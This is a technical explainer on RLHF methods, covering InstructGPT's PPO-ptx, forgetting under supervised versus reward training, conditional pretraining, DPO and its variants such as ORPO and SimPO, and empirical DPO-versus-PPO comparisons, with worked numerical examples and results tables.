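The pretraining examples doubled the training time. With only four examples per episode, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run, so the reward updates were still raising it more than the pretraining updates lowered it. Early tests with 32 examples per episode got better human ratings but took several times as long. The pretraining gradient also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged, while PPO-ptx, which includes it, was less sensitive to the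 learning rate.

### What the added text repaired

The table compares the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, and DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. Their F1 scores measure how well the words of the model's answer match those of a reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match. BLEU is a similar measure for translation. Few-shot tests include worked examples in the prompt, unlike zero-shot tests.

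| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The pretraining text recovered most of what PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and translation. It did little for zero-shot DROP, where SFT, which uses no rewards, had already caused about four-fifths of PPO's loss. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. SFT had apparently changed how the model phrased its answers more than its ability to work them out, since a correct number inside a full sentence gets a low F1 score. PPO's drop in the few-shot test looks more like a real loss of skill.

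The model in the SFT column went through the demonstrations 16 times, but both PPO versions started from a different model that had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. In runs with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the PPO-ptx policy started with higher scores than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2, then fell slightly below it when training continued for twice the usual length. Supervised training evidently doesn't have to lower these scores, and even PPO-ptx only slows their decline.

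Labelers liked the outputs of PPO and PPO-ptx, which adds the next-token term, about equally. The exception was that PPO-ptx did slightly worse at larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Adding pretraining text also brought back some mistakes found on the internet. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, like answer C's claim that the sky reflects the ocean. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave true and informative answers 52% of the time, against 19% for GPT-3. Adding pretraining text cut the PPO model's rate to 29%. The largest model's rate fell only from 75% to 69%, though the effect varied with the wording of the prompt.

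### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't work

Raising β strengthens the KL penalty's pull toward the policy's earlier behavior, but it worked less well than adding next-token training. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ at 0. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A γ of 20 or more restored the scores on both tests with only a small loss of reward.

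The reference model in this sweep was the pretrained GPT model, so the penalty pulled the policy toward a model that still had the missing skills. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the reference model had lost them too.

A better explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. A policy can match the reference model there and still answer differently when given a passage from DROP. Pretraining text covers far more subjects and formats than customers' prompts do. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) fits this explanation. For any test scored from 0 to 1, a model's average score can change by at most the average of √(2 × KL), where the divergence is measured on that test's own prompts. The bound does not depend on the divergence on training prompts. If the divergence were 0.02 on every DROP question, the average score could change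 by at most 0.2.

But a very large β may also do damage. With β at 2, a difference of 10 between two answers' log ratios changes the gap between their rewards by 20 points, while the four example scores span only 3. Such differences are likely when the policy starts from a fine-tuned model and the reference is the pretrained one. Much of each update would then be noise, which could erode skills just as a bad reward could.

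Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA using PPO with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values prevented part of the skill loss but lowered the reward.

### Matching the data or concentrating on high scores

PPO-ptx adds two objectives that would produce very different models if used alone. Suppose 40% of human-written answers to the question about the sky resemble A, 30% resemble B, 20% C and 10% D. Training the model to maximize the likelihood of these answers would move it toward the same proportions, including one answer in five about the ocean. Reward training with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A to D, equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1 would lead to a policy that writes A more than 99.99% of the time.

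In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) describe the contrast as two directions of KL divergence. If π\* is the target, likelihood training reduces KL(π\*, π), which averages over the target's answers. Penalized reward training reduces KL(π, π\*), which averages over the policy's own answers. Suppose the target writes A half the time and B the other half. If the policy always writes A, the first divergence is infinite because the policy gives B no probability, while the second is only log 2, or about 0.69. Reward training can therefore drop a good answer with only a limited increase in divergence, while likelihood training has to keep some probability on every answer in its data.

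Supervised training can concentrate probability too. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model split probability between two versions of a sentence that differ, for example, only in a pronoun. The entropy of this split ranges from 0 bits, when the model puts all the probability on one version, to 1 bit, when the split is even.

| Sentence pairs | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
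| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

On Winogender, GPT-3's figure corresponds to a typical split of 79% to 21% between the two choices, the SFT model's to 89% to 11%, and PPO's to 85% to 15%. Adding pretraining text to the PPO updates brought the split back almost exactly to GPT-3's. The SFT model was the most concentrated of the four, probably because it trained for 16 passes on only one demonstration per prompt and so had little variety to match. These are 2022 models making two-way choices, so the figures are weak evidence of how varied current models' whole answers are.

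The next-token loss measures how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies, since on average it is lowest when the two agree. The SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but people preferred the answers the models gave after more passes. Reward training also raised the loss on ordinary text, with four pretraining examples per episode. Giving better answers is a separate goal from assigning accurate token probabilities, and both kinds of fine-tuning made the probabilities somewhat less accurate.

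Chen and colleagues measured KL(π₀, π), where π₀ is the model before training and π is the model after. This is the extra log-loss the trained model has when predicting the original model's answers. Training Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions produced a KL of 61.1 with SFT on a larger model's answers and 2.6 with GRPO. In this experiment, reward training left the original probabilities largely in place, although the measurement used the original model's own text, not human writing.

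### Forgetting less by training on one's own answers

Work since 2025 has found that reward training preserves a model's existing skills better than supervised fine-tuning does, although the InstructGPT results had suggested that reward training harms them. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task and tested them on others, such as mathematics and safety. The supervised examples were correct answers generated by Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

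| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

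SFT on arithmetic puzzles also made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chat answers with GPT-4's, the original Llama model won 41.6% of the time. It won 0% of the time after SFT and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and with a robot arm learning to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models under different settings to compare the best trade-off each method offered. With GRPO, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, those scores always fell, and in mathematics they fell a lot even when the gains were small. *GFT* (2026) also reports little forgetting from reinforcement learning on general reasoning tests, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting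 in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for following instructions.

The reason appears to be that reward training works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and a checker accepts only A and B. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps A and B in their original proportions, at 0.25 and 0.75, and its divergence from the starting model is 0.92. SFT on examples that all resemble A leads to a policy that always writes A, with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies and rewards of 0 or 1, the policy gradient ends at the nearest correct policy even without a KL penalty.

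Both teams then tested which feature of reward training limits forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a policy only on its own correct answers, without pushing it away from wrong ones, and it kept its old skills about as well as a policy trained with GRPO. A method that pushed the policy away from wrong answers but took all its examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except for instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. In all the successful methods, the policy keeps generating its own training text.

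The text has to come from a recent version of the model, though. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the starting model and trained on the correct ones, the model forgot a lot. This is surprising, because those answers come from the correct policy nearest to the starting model. But the trained model ended up far from where it started, so repeated training on a few fixed samples must have pushed it past that policy. Sampling again at the start of each pass through the prompts left only mild forgetting or none, and it takes much less computation than sampling at every step.

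### Does divergence on the training prompts predict forgetting?

The two teams disagree about KL divergence, and their disagreement bears on InstructGPT's failed repair. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets. They first trained a small image classifier to tell odd from even digits and measured its forgetting on pictures of clothing. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. When they computed the correct labels closest to the classifier's existing predictions and ran supervised training on those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

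That relation between divergence and forgetting may not hold everywhere. If it did, a penalty on the training prompts should protect old skills, and raising β should have worked for InstructGPT. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. One small Qwen model diverged by 34.9 during GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while another diverged by 3.0 during supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14.0. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, each calculated from only six trained models.

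Divergence on the training prompts is therefore a rough guide at best, and InstructGPT's penalty may have covered the wrong text. A direct test would be to apply the same penalty to pretraining text and check whether DROP and SQuADv2 scores recover. The InstructGPT sweep varied only the penalty's strength and its reference model.

### How far the newer results apply to human preferences

The comparison between the two methods is somewhat uneven. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model that mixes one old behavior with one new one. Likelihood training on new examples alone drives the old behavior's share to zero, even though the model could keep it. If 10% of the examples show the old behavior, its share settles at exactly 10%. The reward objective's KL term includes the old behavior in the target from the start. As *Learning Style, Forgetting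 Semantics* (2026) points out, such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives. A fairer comparison would use supervised training with old data mixed in, which is what PPO-ptx's second term supplies.

Shenfeld's and Chen's experiments rewarded correct answers or completed tasks, whereas Lin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They trained OpenLLaMA with RAFT, using the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts per round. The policy was learning from its own fresh answers, which seemed to be what protected the newer models. Yet as its reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, and common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

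Training on a model's own answers apparently doesn't prevent lost skills when the reward comes from preferences. This may be because a correctness check accepts a correct answer in any style, while a preference model also rewards a particular style, which then spreads to tasks where it does harm. But OpenLLaMA was a small, early model, and nobody has yet repeated the newer comparisons on the same models with a preference reward. Developers who train on human preferences should still test for lost skills.

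### Replay, weight averaging or neither

Replay means adding old data to new training. Lin and colleagues compared it with weight averaging, which sets every weight to (1 − α) times its value before reward training plus α times its value afterward. If a weight was 0.4 before and 0.8 after, an α of 0.5 gives 0.6. Averaging lowers the reward somewhat, but it offered a better trade-off between reward and old skills than nearly every alternative they tried, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes and a stronger KL penalty. Using a different α for different layers improved the trade-off further, and the result also held for the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

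Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on translation and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that their 400 million replayed tokens, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, did not cover some skills. They also used at most four times as much replayed data as reward-training data and gave it no extra weight. InstructGPT used eight times as much and weighted it by 27.8, because a ratio of four had not stopped its pretraining loss from rising. The test may therefore underestimate how well replay can work.

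Recent papers differ on whether to add next-token training. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that went through a stage of joint reinforcement learning across many tasks. According to a published summary, its developers added a PTX loss to the reward objective so that the model wouldn't forget valuable data. They picked high-quality examples by hand, whereas InstructGPT drew its pretraining text at random, so the Kimi K2 text should reinforce fewer of the internet's errors but also protect a narrower range of skills. Shenfeld and colleagues used neither a pretraining term nor a KL penalty, and Chen and colleagues used only the penalty. Their results suggest that leaving out the extra text does little harm when the rewards are based on checking correctness.

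### Putting the scores into pretraining

A developer can also do the reverse and add preference scores to next-token training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) worried that large models retain too much of their pretraining data, including insults and bad code, which fine-tuning then has to suppress.

In their best method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of the pretraining text. Each segment that scores above a threshold gets a marker meaning "good" in front of it, and the rest get one meaning "bad". The model then trains on all the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss. To get good text, the user starts the model's output with the "good" marker. The model can still learn facts and grammar from bad text without treating it as an example to follow.

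The effect resembles the Bayesian update in the formula for the best penalized policy. The probability of a text after the "good" marker is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the scorer would label it good. If answers A, B, C and D start out equally likely and would receive the marker 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time, their new probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Good answers become more common, but no single answer gets nearly all the probability.

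Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce offensive language, personal information and breaches of a Python style guide.

- The average offensiveness score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.
- On personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the markers were present throughout. It was 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth.
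- Accuracy on language tests stayed close to that of ordinary pretraining, but the model did worse at writing working code.
- The variety of words in its output fell slightly, with no sign of collapse.

Deleting the low-scoring text was the strongest alternative. It reduced style breaches even more, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from a capable reference model than any other method did.

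These results support using feedback early, but they don't show that conditional training beats PPO. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. Their scorers were a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a style checker, which all measure narrower qualities than a labeler judges when ranking four explanations of the sky. Using only two markers also discards most of the information in a score, because an answer just above the threshold gets the same marker as an excellent one.

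Scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining on it, and a developer may not need to score all of it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* cites Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, whose developers added such markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data and got good results on offensive language.

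## Training on rankings without a separate reward model

The standard procedure uses rankings to train a reward model, then uses that model to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the rankings. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Training needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, and generates no new text.

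### Cancelling the constant

Solved for the score, the best-policy formula reads

r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z

where ρ is the reference model. Nobody can compute Z for real text, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt, β log Z appears in both scores and cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log [π\*(w) / ρ(w)] − β log [π\*(l) / ρ(l)])

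DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π\* and adjusts its weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w) / ρ(w)] − β log [π(l) / ρ(l)])

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/ρ) in place of the reward head's output. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons are plentiful and cover every answer, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as perfect reward training. Real comparisons cover only a tiny share of possible answers, which causes most of DPO's problems.

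### What one update does

Write r̂ for β log(π/ρ). A training step moves the weights in the direction

β × σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

The term in brackets is the next-token gradient on the preferred answer minus that on the rejected one. Every token in the preferred answer gets the same positive weight, and every token in the rejected answer gets the negative of that weight. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the loss into these two parts to study them separately.

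The weight is β times the probability that the policy, read as a preference model, gives to the wrong choice. With β at 0.1 it starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.027 once the preferred answer leads by one point. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper swaps the two answers in one derivation. The gradient in the main text, given here, is the correct one.)

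A small β allows large changes to the model. A one-point lead requires the two log ratios to differ by 10 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue against using one value for every pair. Their method adjusts β for each pair, using the logits that DPO already computes to estimate whether a slightly smaller β would separate the pair better. They report better results than most other preference losses on chat benchmarks.

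### The version for full rankings

The same substitution works in the Plackett-Luce model, where Z cancels in each successive choice:

loss = −Σₖ log [exp(r̂ₖ) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂ⱼ)]

Before training, every r̂ is 0, so each of the 24 orders of A, B, C and D has the same probability and the loss is log 24, or 3.18. With β at 0.1, the first step weights the tokens of A, B, C and D by +0.075, +0.042, −0.008 and −0.108, respectively. Once r̂ falls by one point from each answer to the next, the loss is 1.161, the same as for a reward model with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

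Rafailov and colleagues derived this version, but in their sentiment experiment they split the rankings into pairs. Each film review had four continuations, which gave six pairs.

### The implicit reward

r̂ is called the implicit reward, because a policy trained with DPO can also score answers. The KL penalty in PPO subtracts the same quantity. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any set of scores, exactly one equivalent set has this form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Subtracting β log Z from each score produces that set. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probabilities and β is 0.1, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 0.139, −0.861, −1.861 and −2.861. A's implicit reward is then about as high as it can be, because A has nearly all the probability.

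Like the KL penalty, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

r̂(y) = Σ_t β log [π(y_t) / ρ(y_t)]

Up to a constant factor, these terms are the token rewards that RTO takes from a DPO model.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for the best policy, each of these token terms equals the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward, so it already includes potential-based shaping. DPO can therefore learn which tokens matter from judgments of whole answers. The paper's evidence for this is an illustration in which a correct summary of a post about a job offer was altered to give a salary of 250,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. A DPO-trained model's token rewards changed mainly at the false details. However, comparisons fix only the totals, and many ways of dividing a total among tokens fit the same preferences.

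The same paper shows that searching for the most probable text under a DPO policy is equivalent to searching for the text with the highest penalized reward. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse.

An implicit reward depends more directly on exact wording than a reward head does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the effect of training one token on another's score is scaled by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on which tokens they are and how probable each was. If "scatters", "reflects" and "bends" have the earlier probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the coefficient is 0.98 for "scatters" on itself and −0.12 for "scatters" on "bends". Making "scatters" more likely therefore lowers the implicit reward of a similar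 sentence with "bends". A reward head would have raised that sentence's score if its hidden state was similar, as happened with answer E.

### How the preferred answer becomes less likely

For the pair A over B, with β at 0.1, both log ratios start at 0, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training lowers A's log ratio to −2 and B's to −12, the implicit rewards become −0.2 and −1.2, a gap of 1, and the loss drops to 0.313. Yet A is now only e⁻² = 0.135 times as likely as before. The loss would be just as low if A's log ratio had risen to 1 and B's had fallen to −9, because it depends only on the difference between the two log ratios.

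The probability that A and B lose moves to other answers. If the four answers were the only possible ones and each started at 0.25, A would now have 0.034, B would have almost nothing, and C and D would share the remaining 0.966. The policy would favor A over B, as the labeler did, but it would almost always claim that the sky reflects the ocean or ask about grass. Training on the whole ranking would prevent this result, but real prompts have many possible answers that nobody ranked, and probability could still move to those.

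Each DPO step pushes A's tokens up, so the fall in A's probability must come from the push against B, which changes weights that A also depends on. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They studied it in the simplest setting, with one prompt and one-token answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then applied DPO.

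| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

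The figures show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts. The large fall in the third row is harmless because the meaning stayed the same. The other rows are worse, since a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the output layer turns the hidden state into logits. Suppose one number in the hidden state adds to the logit of "Yes" with a weight of 1, to that of "No" with a weight of −1, and to that of "Never" with a weight of −2. Raising that number widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss. If it rises by 0.5, the three logits change by +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The probability of "Yes" then rises from 0.10 to 0.236, while "No" falls from 0.85 to 0.738 and "Never" from 0.05 to 0.026. This happens because whatever the weights for "No" and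 "Never" share cancels when the loss compares them, and the remaining difference has the same sign as the weight for "Yes".

For longer answers, the theory predicts a larger fall when the two answers have similar hidden states. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity by adding up the hidden states within each answer, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. If the toy hidden states from the reward-model example were such sums, the pair A over B would score −4, and A over its near-copy E would score −0.4. The theory predicts a larger fall for the second pair because its score is higher.

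They then sorted two real preference datasets by this measure and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Without exception, groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers, but on the pairs with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

### When the fall matters

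*From r to Q* offers a different explanation for the falling likelihood of preferred answers, based on SFT. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals −β KL(ρ, π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the four-answer example, the best policy's implicit rewards average −1.36, even though A's is positive. Developers often make the reference model by running SFT on the preferred answers. Those answers then resemble its typical output, so their likelihood should fall on average. In the paper's test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, their likelihood did fall when SFT came first. Without SFT, their implicit rewards stayed above zero.

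SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in base models without it. The two accounts also differ on whether the fall is a problem. If it is a normal part of approaching the best policy, it doesn't need fixing. *AIPO* (2024) supports this view by reporting a policy that improved while both its preferred and its rejected answers became less likely.

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often afterward. Each model learned from pairs of its own answers, with refusals preferred. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of others. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers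 were most distinct by the similarity measure prevented the drop.

A fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is a warning sign, but developers still have to read what the policy writes instead. They have the most reason to suspect training pairs whose two answers are nearly identical.

### Adding a next-token loss on the preferred answer

The usual repair adds the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens:

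loss = DPO loss − α × log π(w) / length of w

PPO-ptx, by comparison, applies the next-token loss to pretraining text. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the combination on Llama-2-70B-Chat in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The model wrote up to 30 solutions to each problem, and each pair contained one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. They tried α from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1, with β at 0.1 on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round.

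| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Next-token loss on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Next-token loss first, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO and next-token loss together | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Doing SFT first was not a substitute for adding the next-token loss to DPO. Combining the two losses also worked better than using the next-token loss alone, which had made wrong solutions more likely along with right ones. The added loss helped most on GSM8K, where DPO alone had made the preferred solutions less likely, rather than slightly more likely as on the other two tests.

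Meta gave the next-token term a coefficient of 0.2 when training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term preserved the desired formatting and stopped preferred answers from losing probability. The team also removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the DPO loss after seeing models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss was raising and lowering their probability at the same time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows the next-token term as a single setting in TRL, a popular open library.

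However, a next-token loss trains the model to produce the preferred answer, even if that answer is bad and was only ranked above a worse one. For the pair C over D, DPO alone can satisfy the ranking by making both answers less likely, but the added term directly makes C's claim about the ocean more likely. If C has ten tokens and α is 1, the term gives each token a weight of 0.1, twice DPO's initial weight. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair, while the term's weight stays at 0.1. Applying the term only to the top answer in each ranking would reduce the risk of reinforcing a bad answer.

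All the preferred solutions in Pang and colleagues' experiments had correct final answers, so their results can't show this kind of harm. The results also don't show whether the term helps on general instructions or when the answers come from other models. In the refusal experiment, a next-token term prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

### ORPO and SimPO

Some methods, including ORPO and SimPO, drop the reference model and compare the likelihoods of answers directly. Both use an answer's average log-probability per token. The exponential of this average, p, is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

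*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

loss = −log p_w − λ log σ(log [p_w / (1 − p_w)] − log [p_l / (1 − p_l)])

If p is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the next-token part is 0.511 and the preference part, before multiplying by λ, is 0.251. The method compares odds because they separate the two answers more than probabilities do. Here the log odds differ by 1.25 and the log probabilities by 0.69. The preference part therefore becomes small sooner and suppresses the rejected answer less, which matters when the model is still learning the task from the same examples.

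Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, leave out the next-token part and require a minimum lead γ:

loss = −log σ(β log p_w − β log p_l − γ)

With β at 2 and γ at 1, the same two answers give a loss of 0.519. This β is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum. The argument for dropping the reference model is that the policy doesn't use it when generating text. After DPO training, the policy still gave the preferred answer a lower average log-probability in nearly half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

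The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. In the "Instruct" columns, the models trained on their own answers. CPO, another loss without a reference model, compares total log-likelihoods and adds a next-token term.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
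| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

The results showing SimPO ahead come from the team that proposed it. On Arena-Hard it beat DPO by only 1.2 points with Llama 3 Instruct, and on MT-Bench the methods were hard to tell apart. Much of SimPO's performance came from length normalization. Without it, the Mistral scores fell to 11.9 and 19.1, and the policy wrote long, repetitive text.

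Both losses with a next-token term score below DPO throughout the table, but the closest comparison doesn't clearly show that the term hurts chat quality. CPO resembles SimPO without length normalization, except that it adds a next-token term and has no margin. It scored lower than that version of SimPO on Mistral Base (9.8 against 11.9) but higher on Mistral Instruct (23.8 against 19.1).

Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, but it also means that the loss no longer explicitly keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift, and they acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

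Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested how much protection the fixed data provides. They showed that SimPO's core matches reward training with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty, then ran that objective with RLOO on fresh summaries. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version did worse than the SFT model, even at low learning rates, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. These were single runs, but they suggest that SimPO's objective is safer on a fixed set of answers than on fresh ones.

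### DPO against PPO on the same preferences

The first comparisons favored DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests with a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. But plain PPO has often been a weak baseline, and the PPO model in the dialogue tests did no better than the base model.

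*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two methods more carefully. Both started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and used the same comparisons, at most 60,908 per dataset, including to train PPO's reward model. The table gives the average score over six categories of tests. The SFT model's average was 56.8.

| Preference data | Who judged | DPO | PPO |
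|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website voters | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model much less safe. Without that dataset, PPO trailed by 0.2 points on safety.

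The choice of comparison data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. AI-judged data usually did best, especially when the judge rated qualities such as helpfulness separately and the ratings were averaged. Volunteers' votes from Chatbot Arena did worst. Preference training hardly changed factual knowledge with any dataset.

Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. When the reward model instead picked the best of several SFT answers, the same change raised the average from 56.9 to 61.1. For DPO-style training, Meng and colleagues had a reward model choose the preferred and rejected answers, and a stronger reward model also produced significantly better policies.

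During PPO, the reward model keeps scoring answers from the current policy. In the four-answer example, a PPO policy that drifted toward C would soon sample C, receive a low score and become less likely to write it again. DPO trained only on the pair A over B would not penalize this drift. A developer can get the same advantage with online DPO, which has the current policy write new pairs, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss.

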